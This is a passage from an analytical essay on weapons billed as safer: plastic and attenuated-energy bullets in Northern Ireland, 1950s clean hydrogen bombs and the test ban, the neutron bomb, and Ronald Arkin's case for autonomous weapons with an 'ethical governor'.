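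The harder material may well be the cause. Metress and Metress (1987), in *The Anatomy of Plastic Bullet Damage and Crowd Control*, found that plastic bullets tended to cause more serious injuries to the skull and brain. But the 2009 review *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile* describes plastic rounds as more accurate and less damaging than rubber ones. It quotes death rates similar to those above and warns that they may mislead, because projectiles vary so much in their power to wound.

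The way soldiers and police fired the bullets also mattered. British Irish Rights Watch gives an estimated range for 13 of the deaths, and in ten of them it was ten yards or less, although the guidelines recommended at least 20. In every death for which the group records the site of the wound, the bullet hit the head or chest. From 1981 to 1989 the army killed one person for about every 2,500 plastic bullets it fired, and the police one for every 4,900. These rates rest on only 11 deaths, but both forces used the same bullet, so the difference, if real, must come from how and where each force fired it.

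Faulty equipment added to the danger. The gun that killed 11-year-old Stephen McConomy in 1982 was defective. In 1997 the authorities withdrew two batches of bullets, one because they flew too fast and the other because they were too heavy. The security forces also kept the old gun until 1994, although a state-owned manufacturer had a more accurate launcher, the Arwen, ready for demonstration by 1979. The Omega Foundation attributes the delay to cost and a lack of political will.

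### The campaign for a ban and the Patten report

Emma Groves lost both eyes in 1971 when a soldier fired a rubber bullet into her home. After a police officer killed Sean Downes at a march in August 1984, she helped found the United Campaign Against Plastic Bullets. The European Parliament called on member states to ban such bullets, according to Morning Star's *Rubber bullets might kill people*. In 2002 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called for an end to their use in riots, but neither body could compel the British government to comply.

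The best chance of a ban came after the 1998 peace agreement, when an independent commission chaired by the politician Chris Patten reviewed policing. In its chapter on *Public Order Policing* (1999), the commission wrote that all its members had at first wanted to recommend giving up plastic bullets immediately. They decided against it because rioters in Northern Ireland used petrol bombs, blast bombs and sometimes guns. Officers could not safely get close enough to use batons, and without plastic bullets they would turn to live rounds sooner. American police departments told the commission that they would shoot petrol bombers with live ammunition, and a Dutch chief constable said much the same about petrol and blast bombs.

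The argument for a safer version is most persuasive here, because the alternative to the plastic bullet might have been a rifle. British Irish Rights Watch replied that English forces had dealt with serious riots without either. That comparison is not quite fair, since English rioters rarely attacked with blast bombs or firearms. A stronger point is that police in Northern Ireland also sometimes managed with few or no plastic bullets. They reported firing only one during the annual confrontation at Drumcree in July 1999, and none in Derry between 1998 and the summer of 2005.

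The commission did not accept the existing weapon and called for immediate and substantial investment in research to find a less lethal alternative. But the Ministry of Defence had been developing a new plastic bullet, the L21A1, since 1997, before the commission existed, and introduced it in June 2001. According to the Omega Foundation, officials came to regard the L21A1 as the alternative the commission had asked for. In February 2004 a minister said there was still no acceptable substitute on the market, and the next year the research led to the AEP. The official who monitored the police reforms said the AEP was simply a different type of plastic bullet.

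### Injuries in hospital records

The most informative hospital study covers one week in July 1996, when a dispute over a Protestant march at Drumcree set off riots across Northern Ireland. Doctors at six hospitals treated 155 people for 172 plastic bullet injuries, of which 19 percent were to the head, face or neck, 20 percent to the chest or abdomen and 61 percent to the limbs. The hospitals admitted 42 of the patients, three of them to intensive care, and all survived.

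The study also showed that the official injury figures were too low. The police inspectorate reported 20 injuries for the first eight months of 1996, and the police later gave a figure of 73 for the whole year, according to Hansard (1997). The doctors had counted far more than either figure in a week.

This undercounting undermines a widely quoted comparison by the Omega Foundation, which reported that more than 10 percent of L21A1 rounds had caused an injury, against 1.14 percent for the old plastic bullet. The Police Ombudsman has examined every police shot since April 2001, but nobody had recorded injuries from the old bullet nearly as carefully. Much of the apparent increase probably comes from better records.

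Other evidence suggests that the L21A1 could be quite accurate when police fired it under scrutiny. British Irish Rights Watch summarises the ombudsman's findings on two Belfast riots in 2002, in which police bullets made 42 recorded hits. Forty were to the legs, groin, hips or nearby, one was to an arm, one was to a chest, and none was to the head. The same document lists 22 people whose solicitors recorded injuries between 2000 and 2002, including hits to the chin, breastbone and ribs. Some of these hits came from soldiers, whose shots the ombudsman does not investigate.

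The early record of the AEP is worse. After three outbreaks of rioting between July and September 2005, doctors identified 14 patients with 18 injuries. Six injuries were to the head, face or neck and three to the chest. Seven patients had to be admitted to hospital and five needed surgery. The doctors thought the pattern of injuries looked more like the one from older plastic bullets than the one from the L21A1.

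Police and soldiers fired 519 AEPs in those months, or about 87 for each head, face or neck injury. In the 1996 week, they fired up to 8,165 of the old plastic bullets, or about 250 for each such injury. Six injuries are too few for a reliable rate, and some casualties in both periods may have avoided hospital for fear of arrest. The AEP's designers had also promised milder head injuries, not fewer, and 14 patients are too few to test that.

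### Why the deaths stopped

The absence of deaths since 1989 is weak evidence that the redesigned bullets are safer. Between 1990 and 1998, before those bullets existed, the security forces fired about 13,600 of the old plastic bullets without killing anybody. At the rate of the previous years, that many rounds would have caused three or four deaths. Luck and the more accurate gun introduced in 1994 may each explain part of the difference.

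The security forces then fired too few L21A1s to show whether the bullet was any less deadly. They had used somewhat more than 400 by the end of October 2002, and fired no more before the AEP replaced it. Even at the old plastic bullet's death rate, 400 rounds would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths on average, and the 519 AEPs fired in 2005 would cause about 0.1. A new design would have to be fired nearly 15,000 times without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was less deadly than the old one.

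The fall in the number of rounds fired is enough to explain most of the change. The average was about 4,700 rounds a year from 1981 to 1989, although that includes 29,695 in 1981, the year of the republican hunger strikes. The total in 2000 was 26.

The rules also became much stricter in August 1999. Until then, officers in Northern Ireland could fire plastic bullets to protect property or preserve the peace, and individual gunners could decide when to open fire. The new rules allowed their use only to protect people from death or injury, and required a very senior officer to authorise it and the police to treat the bullets like live ammunition. But most of the fall in use came earlier, from 8,165 rounds in 1996 to 1,237 in 1998, as political talks eased the disputes over marches and international observers arrived to watch the police. The peace process therefore probably reduced use more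 than the new rules did, at least at first.

Strict rules did not prevent heavy use when violence returned. Police and soldiers fired 486 AEPs over two days in September 2005, during the worst rioting in a decade. Some rioters were shooting at them with live ammunition.

The police still use the weapon, and fired it during the disorder of June 2026 (Carroll and Mohdin, 2026, *Plastic bullets fired in bid to control riots in Belfast*). According to 4ni's *Ombudsman Rules PSNI's Use Of Force During June Disorder Proportionate* (2026), officers fired 20 AEPs on the night of 10 June, 15 in Glengormley and five in Portadown, and the Police Ombudsman judged the force proportionate after examining body-worn video.

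### Evidence from other countries

The main international evidence is *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), which combined 26 studies published since 1990, covering 1,984 people. Of these, 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disability. About half of the deaths followed injuries to the head or neck. The researchers concluded that the projectiles do not appear appropriate for crowd control.

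The 3 percent death rate in the review does not show how likely a rubber bullet is to kill someone it hits, because most of the studies cover patients who reached a hospital, and some cover only the worst cases. One forensic study from Israel covers 17 people, all of whom died, and accounts for almost a third of the deaths in the review. Another study, of 154 patients with eye injuries, accounts for just over half of the permanent disabilities. Haar and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and did not try to estimate how often a shot causes death or disability.

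The weapons also varied too much for the totals to describe any one of them. Israeli and Palestinian cases account for 42 of the 53 deaths, many of them caused by rubber-coated metal bullets or bullets made of metal and plastic. The five studies from Northern Ireland cover 378 people, of whom four died, all in one study of chest injuries, and five were permanently disabled. The review supports restricting bullets that contain metal, but it is much less informative about whether the AEP is safer than earlier plastic rounds.

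More recent work has found the same basic problem. A 2023 fact sheet from Lethal in Disguise, a project on crowd-control weapons, describes these projectiles as inaccurate from a distance and potentially lethal at close range. This leaves few distances at which a shot is safe, and a softer nose doesn't improve accuracy. The biomechanics paper *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets* refers to dozens of chest injuries from police projectiles during the 2025 unrest in Los Angeles.

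### Whether the "less lethal" label led to more use

It is very hard to believe that every plastic bullet replaced a live one. In 1981 the security forces fired an average of 81 a day. The Patten commission noted that they had sometimes fired hundreds in a single night, and questioned whether they had had no alternative each time. It also thought officers resorted to plastic bullets sooner because they had few other options between a baton and a gun.

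The label probably contributed. The Omega Foundation believes the loose early guidelines led officers to see the bullets as normal equipment instead of lethal firearms. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of police force that still ranks such projectiles level with the baton. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review of eye injuries, suggests that underreporting of the risks may lead to "prolonged and increasingly liberal use". This would be offsetting use, but the review does not measure it.

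After the L21A1 arrived, use in Northern Ireland rose from 26 rounds in 2000 to 109 in 2001 and at least 322 in 2002, then fell to none for two years. It jumped again in 2005, soon after the AEP arrived. The severity of the rioting explains these changes better than confidence in a new bullet does.

The evidence that the rules on distance became looser is clearer. The guidelines for the old plastic bullet recommended a minimum of 20 yards. Those for the L21A1 kept a 20-metre minimum for riots, but let specialist units fire it from one metre when they would otherwise have used a gun. In 2005 the AEP guidelines for both the police and the army set the general minimum at one metre, and the police could fire from closer if there was a serious and immediate risk to life. The government's medical advisers had not found the AEP any safer for the chest, and most of the deaths in Northern Ireland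 had followed shots from ten yards or less.

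## Clean nuclear bombs and the ban on testing

Unlike the makers of the M85 bomblet and the AEP, who were defending finished products, American weapons scientists in the 1950s opposed a ban on nuclear tests for the sake of a weapon they had yet to develop. They wanted a hydrogen bomb with almost no fallout, and they could develop it only by exploding more hydrogen bombs. The case for building advanced AI in order to learn how to align it has the same form. The scientists' argument had a drawback that the earlier ones did not. Each test in the atmosphere released radioactivity immediately, while the benefit would come only if the research succeeded, the armed forces adopted the result and a nuclear war then took place.

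### What "clean" meant

Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium into radioactive fragments. Libby (1956), in *The Radioactive Fallout and Radioactive Strontium*, put their weight at about two pounds for every 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent. Libby was a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme. His rule of thumb was that the mixture's radioactivity falls tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold. A few of the fragments last much longer than the rest, notably strontium-90, which collects in bones, and caesium-137.

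Fusion joins light atoms and leaves no such fragments, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to start it. Most designs also end with a second round of fission, in which fast neutrons from the fusion fuel split atoms in a surrounding uranium shell. Making the shell of lead instead makes the bomb cleaner and weaker.

A "95 percent clean" bomb got 5 percent of its energy from fission. In a 10-megaton version, fission released as much energy as 500,000 tons of TNT, more than 30 times as much as the Hiroshima explosion.

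The fission share also leaves out a second source of radioactivity, which Time's *Science Measured Fall Out* described. Neutrons, which fusion produces in large numbers, escape from the bomb and enter atoms of common elements around it, making many of them radioactive.

### The "humanitarian" bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, and about two-thirds of the yield came from fission. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died that September. Fallout became a worldwide political issue, and calls for a test ban soon followed.

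The next big Pacific series, in 1956, included two cleaner designs, Zuni (about 85 percent clean) and Navajo (about 95 percent). On 19 July, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss, Chairman, U. S. Atomic Energy Commission* reported progress towards weapons with "maximum effect in the immediate area of a target" and little widespread fallout. It added that the tests had been important from a humanitarian as well as a military point of view.

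Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thought it part of the madness of the time that grown men could call a hydrogen bomb "humanitarian". The rest of the 1956 series gave him some support, because the AEC was still developing dirty bombs after showing that it could build a cleaner one. Another shot, Tewa, got most of its 5 megatons from fission and released almost six times as much fission energy as Zuni and Navajo combined.

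### Forty minutes with the president

By the spring of 1957, pressure for a test ban was growing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer appealed for one in April, and the chemist Linus Pauling's petition followed in June. American diplomats in London were discussing a suspension of tests.

On 24 June three physicists met President Eisenhower and told him that further tests could produce virtually clean weapons. They were Ernest Lawrence, who had helped to found the Livermore weapons laboratory in California; Edward Teller, the country's best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb; and Mark Mills, who worked at Livermore. The meeting lasted 40 minutes, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of the bomb's designers.

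Two days later Eisenhower predicted at a press conference that within a few years there would be "an absolutely clean bomb", with "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders". At the next one, on 3 July, Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, said that scientists had already cut fallout by at least 90 percent, and that Lawrence and Teller believed they could now get it down to 4 percent of what the original bomb produced. But he also insisted that his offer to suspend tests, with proper inspection, still stood. He thought the political and psychological gains were worth some scientific disadvantage.

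The scientists' position on sharing the technology was less clear. At the end of the June meeting, Eisenhower suggested giving it to "the other fellow" too. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea. Nine days later, Eisenhower told reporters that the scientists wanted the Russians to have it as soon as the tests had proved it. Sharing mattered because clean American bombs would not protect Americans from the fallout of dirty Soviet ones.

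The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the whole discussion stupid. According to a White House *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957), he said that no weapon could be clean if it did a dirty job.

### The case for more tests

The best statement of the argument is a memo that one of Strauss's aides sent to the White House. In *Reasons for Further Nuclear Testing*, Morse (1958) accepted that tests did some harm, but argued that a nuclear war fought with existing weapons would contaminate the world far more heavily, and that stopping the tests would remove the only alternative. He suggested that India might accept the slight hazard of testing to avoid the much greater hazard of fallout from other countries' wars.

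A rough calculation gives some support to the argument that clean bombs could prevent more fallout in a war than testing them would cause. In March 1958 Eisenhower's national security adviser, Robert Cutler, reported on a war game in which the players exploded 7,000 megatons. Tests at that time came to perhaps 10 to 15 megatons a year. If clean designs removed 90 percent of the fallout from such a war, then even with a 1 percent chance of war, the expected reduction would match the fallout from about four to six years of testing. That holds only if both sides would otherwise have used dirty weapons and both would replace them with clean ones.

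Morse acknowledged that clean weapons were unlikely to replace dirty ones. Almost all military men objected that clean weapons were heavier, used more nuclear material and would not fit existing missiles and aircraft. Their plans relied on blast and heat, and they counted radioactivity as a bonus. Morse replied that the extra weight was temporary and that political leaders might forbid the use of dirty weapons anyway.

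He also wrote in his memo that a clean weapon can be made dirty "almost by adjustment", while a dirty one must be redesigned to become clean. He offered this as an advantage, since the United States would keep its full deterrent while promising to use clean weapons. But no other country could have relied on that promise, because an inspector who found a clean bomb could not know that it would still be clean when dropped.

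### Dulles, Rabi and Bethe

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles listened to the scientists' appeal but remained sceptical. He then wrote to Eisenhower, urging him not to change his position on a test ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that a year later Dulles approved the plans for the next tests but did not want them to prevent the United States from agreeing to suspend testing afterwards.

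Other physicists argued that testing would help the Soviet Union more than the United States. In October 1957 Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that American scientists believed the Soviet missile warhead had a defect. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he relayed advice to consider stopping tests at once, before the Soviets could correct the defect.

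Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, took a similar view. In the spring of 1958 he presented the National Security Council with a study of the effects of a test ban. He later recalled that most of those present, including "all sorts of generals", listened in stony silence, and that only Dulles asked questions. Eisenhower's science advisers, including Bethe, then told him that a halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead for a few years, and that the country would otherwise lose it.

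This was a better answer to Morse than denying that clean bombs were possible. If both sides continued testing, neither could control what the other learned. The Soviet Union could have used the extra years to make its warheads cleaner, but also to make them lighter or larger.

### The demonstration that did not happen

In July 1957, Eisenhower promised to let other countries measure the fallout from any future test. In *The President's News Conference* of 26 March, Eisenhower (1958) announced that the United Nations would choose scientists to watch a large explosion in the Pacific that summer. In the State Department's earlier version, *Draft Presidential Statement*, he was to promise a shot "better than 90% free of radioactive fallout", but in the text he read out, he promised only that fallout would be "drastically reduced".

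Livermore planned to explode the device on a barge at Bikini, surrounded by shields of lead and boron-treated paraffin to absorb neutrons that would otherwise make the seawater radioactive. The device weighed ten tons without the shields. The test could have confirmed that the explosion was mostly fusion, but it would have been poor evidence about a weapon used in war, because no aircraft or missile would carry the shields. Cluster bomblets tested on a gravel range also had more favorable conditions than they would in war.

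Senator Clinton Anderson, who distrusted Strauss, said on television that spring that the AEC would hold some clean bomb tests if it really believed Strauss, its chairman. Strauss in effect accused him of lying. But that summer the United States cancelled the demonstration that UN observers were due to attend.

In February 1958, Teller and another physicist, Albert Latter, took the argument to the public in a Life magazine article, "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests", which they followed with a book. They argued for clean weapons and played down the danger of fallout from the tests needed to develop them. That June, the Soviet journal Atomic Energy published a hostile review of the book in the same issue as a paper by Andrei Sakharov.

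### Sakharov's calculation

In December 1957, O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that even a pure fusion bomb would make radioactive carbon. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958), his colleague Sakharov, then a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, worked out how many people this carbon would harm.

1. A megaton of fission releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons. A megaton of fusion releases almost the same number, because the two processes yield about one neutron for every 120 and 110 million electronvolts of energy respectively.
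2. Nitrogen in the air captures the neutrons and turns into carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. Plants absorb it, and people eat the plants.
3. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the same way. From the natural rate of production and the natural level in living things, Sakharov inferred that one megaton would eventually cause 4.5 million decays in each gram of carbon.
4. Carbon makes up about 18 percent of the body, so the dose comes to 0.00075 roentgens per person. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what someone receives from natural sources in a lifetime, and it is spread over some 8,000 years.
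5. Sakharov assumed a future population of 30 billion and one hereditary disease for every 10,000 roentgens of combined dose. This gave 2,200 cases per megaton. He tripled the figure to allow for cancer and other effects, and so arrived at 6,600.

Strontium and caesium raised the total by half, to about 10,000 per megaton. On these figures, a bomb with no fission would still harm two-thirds as many people as an ordinary one. The table applies his figure of 6,600 to five tests, using approximate yields.

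| Test | Total yield (megatons) | Share from fission | Fission yield (megatons) | People harmed by carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1954 | 15 | 67% | 10 | 99,000 |
| Zuni, 1956 | 3.5 | 15% | 0.5 | 23,000 |
| Navajo, 1956 | 4.5 | 5% | 0.2 | 30,000 |
| Tewa, 1956 | 5 | 87% | 4.4 | 33,000 |
| Largest Soviet test, 1961 | 50 | 3% | 1.5 | 330,000 |

The largest bomb the Soviets tested, which Sakharov helped to design, best shows the difference between the two measures. According to *History of the Teller–Ulam design*, its makers replaced the uranium shell with lead shortly before the test, which roughly halved the yield and meant that almost 97 percent of it came from fusion. By the standard Strauss and Teller used, it was one of the cleanest bombs ever exploded, but it did more long-term harm than any other by Sakharov's figures.

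#### The no-threshold assumption

All of this assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation can do harm. If harm is strictly proportional to dose, then at Sakharov's rate one roentgen to each of a million people causes 300 cases, and so does a thousandth of a roentgen to each of a billion people. But if doses below some threshold are harmless, the radioactive carbon from tests may have hurt nobody.

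Sakharov argued that a single act of ionisation can alter a gene, so even the weakest dose carries a proportionate chance of damage. Official bodies still use this proportional rule to estimate risk, but nobody can confirm it at such low doses, because the extra cases would be too few to detect among the far larger number with other causes.

Sakharov's other assumptions have held up surprisingly well in combination, though not individually. In an appendix to the 1990 reprint of the paper, the physicist Frank von Hippel judged the population dose about four times too high and the harm per unit of dose about six times too low, so the errors nearly cancelled out. In a later review, *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) combined UN dose estimates with American estimates of cancer risk. He estimated that the carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests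 would cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious health effects, spread over thousands of years. Scaling up Sakharov's estimate gives about 3 million.

The agreement is partly luck. Sakharov expected a third of the harm to be hereditary disease, but studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no demonstrable genetic effects in their descendants. His estimate of cancer risk was too low, which offset that error. Von Hippel also notes that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is diluting the carbon-14, an effect that both Sakharov and the UN left out. Better cancer treatment could also reduce the number of deaths.

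People who care mainly about the next few generations have more reason to want clean bombs than Sakharov allowed. Ninety percent of the dose from radioactive carbon arrives after 2050, while the fission products have already delivered most of theirs. In the UN figures, removing every fission product would have cut the total dose from testing by only about 13 percent, but the dose received before 2050 by about 60 percent. In a war, the immediate danger would come from intense local fallout, which can kill within weeks, and a lower fission share would greatly reduce it. Sakharov's calculation is much stronger as an objection to testing than as proof that clean weapons would be no better in use.

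### The moratorium and the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries exploded 264 megatons, well over half the total yield of all atmospheric tests in history.

Sakharov had tried to persuade Khrushchev that some of the planned tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Talks on a complete ban later stalled over how many inspections of suspicious tremors each side would allow. Sakharov then urged his government to accept a ban on all tests except those underground, and it did. In 1963 the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

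It is hard to say how much the clean bomb campaign delayed limits on testing. The Soviet Union accounted for three-quarters of the megatonnage tested from 1958 to 1962, and Teller's campaign was not the reason for its tests. Eisenhower never withdrew his offer of a suspension. The campaign may have delayed the moratorium by about a year, counting from the White House meeting, and the United States carried out a large test series in the Pacific during that time.

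### Clean designs and the stockpile

The defenders were right that cleaner bombs were possible. Navajo's fission yield was roughly a fortieth of Bravo's, or about a thirteenth per megaton of total yield. The United States also stockpiled clean versions of at least two large bombs, the Mark 36 and the Mark 41.

But clean bombs did not replace ordinary weapons. According to the reference article *Thermonuclear weapon*, all current American and British warheads get most of their energy from fission. Weight was probably the main reason. Livermore's director, Herbert York, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The two American designs weighed six tons and more than eight tons, far too much for the missiles then under development. The changes that reduced total fallout also required more fission in the small bomb that started the explosion.

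Neutrons were another problem. Designers considered surrounding the bomb with boron to capture them, but boron captures only slow neutrons. The plastic needed to slow them down produced radioactive carbon in the explosion, so "you're back where you started from," as a Livermore designer told Herken.

In 1956 the same laboratory was also close to a compact warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, which promised twice the yield for its weight but much more fallout. After Teller became Livermore's director in 1958, he kept the laboratory's resources on this warhead while arguing in Life magazine for clean ones. He may have seen no conflict, since both kinds needed tests. But the armed forces wanted small warheads much more than clean ones, and the tests went toward what they wanted.

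Morse had warned that ending tests would prevent the development of small, clean nuclear explosives, but the 1963 treaty let designers continue testing underground. Shelton (1992), in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer*, notes that every American test since the treaty had been underground. Decades of further testing did not produce a clean arsenal, which suggests that lack of demand was a bigger obstacle than lack of tests. Very large designs are harder to test underground, so the treaty may still have held back some of them.

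### Casualties, and the fall in fallout

Estimates of cancers from atmospheric testing range from hundreds to millions, depending on the population and the period.

Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout in the Marshall Islands would cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 people who lived there during the tests, in addition to the more than 10,000 they would have had anyway. The share caused by radiation was much higher among the 82 people exposed to Bravo's fallout on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll, for whom the researchers attributed about half of all cancers to radiation.

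The institute's 1997 study of radioactive iodine from tests in Nevada led to an estimate of 11,000 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers in the United States, with a central figure of 49,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer. The iodine came largely from small fission bombs, so clean hydrogen bombs would have prevented few of these cancers. The worldwide estimate of 1.3 to 5.2 million covers only carbon-14 and includes people who won't be born for thousands of years.

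The treaty cut the yearly explosive yield of atmospheric tests by about 97 percent. The world's atmospheric tests averaged about 63 megatons a year from 1958 to 1962. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980, but their tests totaled only 31 megatons, less than 2 megatons a year. According to UN figures, the average person's annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, around 5 percent of natural background radiation, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. For redesign alone to match the treaty's cut, every tested bomb would have had to get about 97 percent less energy from fission, and the tests would still have produced as much carbon-14.

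Underground testing was a safer version of the test rather than of the bomb. It worked because rock trapped nearly all the fission products and absorbed the neutrons that would have made carbon-14 in the air. Other countries could check compliance by sampling the atmosphere for fresh fallout. None of this required bomb designers to cooperate or the armed forces to change what they wanted to buy.

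Once fallout had largely disappeared from milk and children's teeth, so did much of the public pressure for a complete ban on testing, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

### The neutron bomb

The dispute returned in 1977, when news broke that the United States planned to build a neutron bomb for use in Europe. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that lets most of its neutrons escape, so that radiation kills soldiers inside their tanks while the blast does less damage to nearby towns. Supporters argued that NATO's threat to use such a weapon on West German soil would be more believable, and so would deter a Soviet attack better. Critics in Western Europe and Congress, and Soviet propagandists in a large campaign, replied that a weapon causing less collateral damage would be easier to use, and that its first use could set off a full nuclear war. President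 Carter postponed production in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States, which later dismantled them. Nobody has used a neutron bomb in war, so the critics' fear remains untested, but Morse had wanted clean weapons partly because they would be easier to use. In his 1958 memo, he complained that fear of all-out war kept the United States from using any nuclear weapons in smaller wars, and recommended clean weapons as a way out of this "straitjacket".

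## Autonomous weapons said to be more humane than soldiers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Under this broad definition, armies have long used autonomous weapons, since a landmine explodes when its victim triggers it, without an operator. The submunitions in SMArt 155 and BONUS shells also qualify. Their ability to detect their own targets counts as a safety feature under the cluster munitions treaty, which exempts them partly for that reason.

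Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has funded, argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. His argument treats the autonomous weapon as a safer version of the human soldier.

### Soldiers as the baseline

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives several reasons why robots might behave more humanely than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unclear who the target is. It does not feel fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. It could combine information from more sensors, faster than a person can, and report any violations by the soldiers around it. Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. That tendency may have contributed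 to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

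These answers are disturbing, but they mostly measure attitudes and lesser abuses. They do not show how many civilians the troops killed unlawfully, so they provide no baseline for comparing soldiers with robots. Many civilians also die when calm attackers misidentify the target or accept the deaths as proportionate. A robot without anger would prevent those deaths only if it was also better at recognising people and weighing consequences.

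Arkin is more cautious than many who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called his own research "baby-steps" and supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He repeated this in the counterpoint to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, adding that he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. He would use them only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and only alongside soldiers. The later *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the average human soldier's performance as the standard.

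One of Arkin's restrictions weakens his case. He wants to keep the robots out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet many civilians, and reserve them for intense wars between states. But the survey covered troops fighting a counterinsurgency. The robots would not be used in the kind of war that the best evidence for them comes from, and in the wars where armies did use them, there would be fewer civilians whose lives they could spare.

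### The ethical governor

Arkin's main technical proposal is an "ethical governor", software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. He took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. A human must first authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The governor then runs four checks.

| Check | Question | Inputs required | If the answer is no |
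|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is it certain enough that this is an enemy target? | Sensor data, a certainty score and a threshold set before the mission | Hold fire or gather more information |
| Prohibitions | Is the attack free of any forbidden feature? | The laws of war, the mission's rules, and the locations of hospitals, landmarks and permitted attack zones | Block the attack and report the rule it would break |
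| Obligation | Do the mission's rules require an attack on this target? | Orders for the mission | Do not attack |
| Proportionality | Can some weapon and aiming point keep civilian harm acceptable? | Estimates of people and buildings within range of each weapon, and the target's military importance | Try a less powerful weapon, then block the attack |

For the last check, officers rate the target's importance from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 1 allowed no collateral damage and a rating of 5 allowed even a high level. The designers chose these limits only for illustration.

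Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

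The second result exposes a weakness in the method, though one that would be easy to fix. The software starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable way to use it, so it never compared the bomb with the drone's smaller missiles. In the simulation's invented figures, one of those missiles had only a 20 percent chance of stopping the convoy, against 90 percent for the bomb, but it endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000. A careful commander would have considered the missile, but might still have chosen the bomb.

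A more serious limitation is that the simulation supplied the governor with facts, in statements such as "target is discriminated". Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming machines could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. So the tests showed that software can apply rules to a correct description of a battlefield, which is much easier than producing the description.

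No army is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with a governor of this kind. Parts of the design are now dated, but newer software would need the same inputs.

### Errors that a better machine could avoid

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and one of the best-known campaigners for a ban, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman replied to Arkin in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). They argued that sensors could establish that something was a human being but not much else. That claim looks weak now, since current AI systems can describe a scene in considerable detail. Their more durable point is that the law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition test. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. When fighters wear no uniform, the difference may depend on what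 a person intends to do next.

Soldiers get this wrong too, so the objection does not defeat Arkin's comparison. But it does show why accuracy on clear images would be poor evidence of accuracy in a war, where the enemy also has a reason to deceive the machine. The Harpy, an existing Israeli weapon, flies around until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and attacks unless the signal is friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar beside an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

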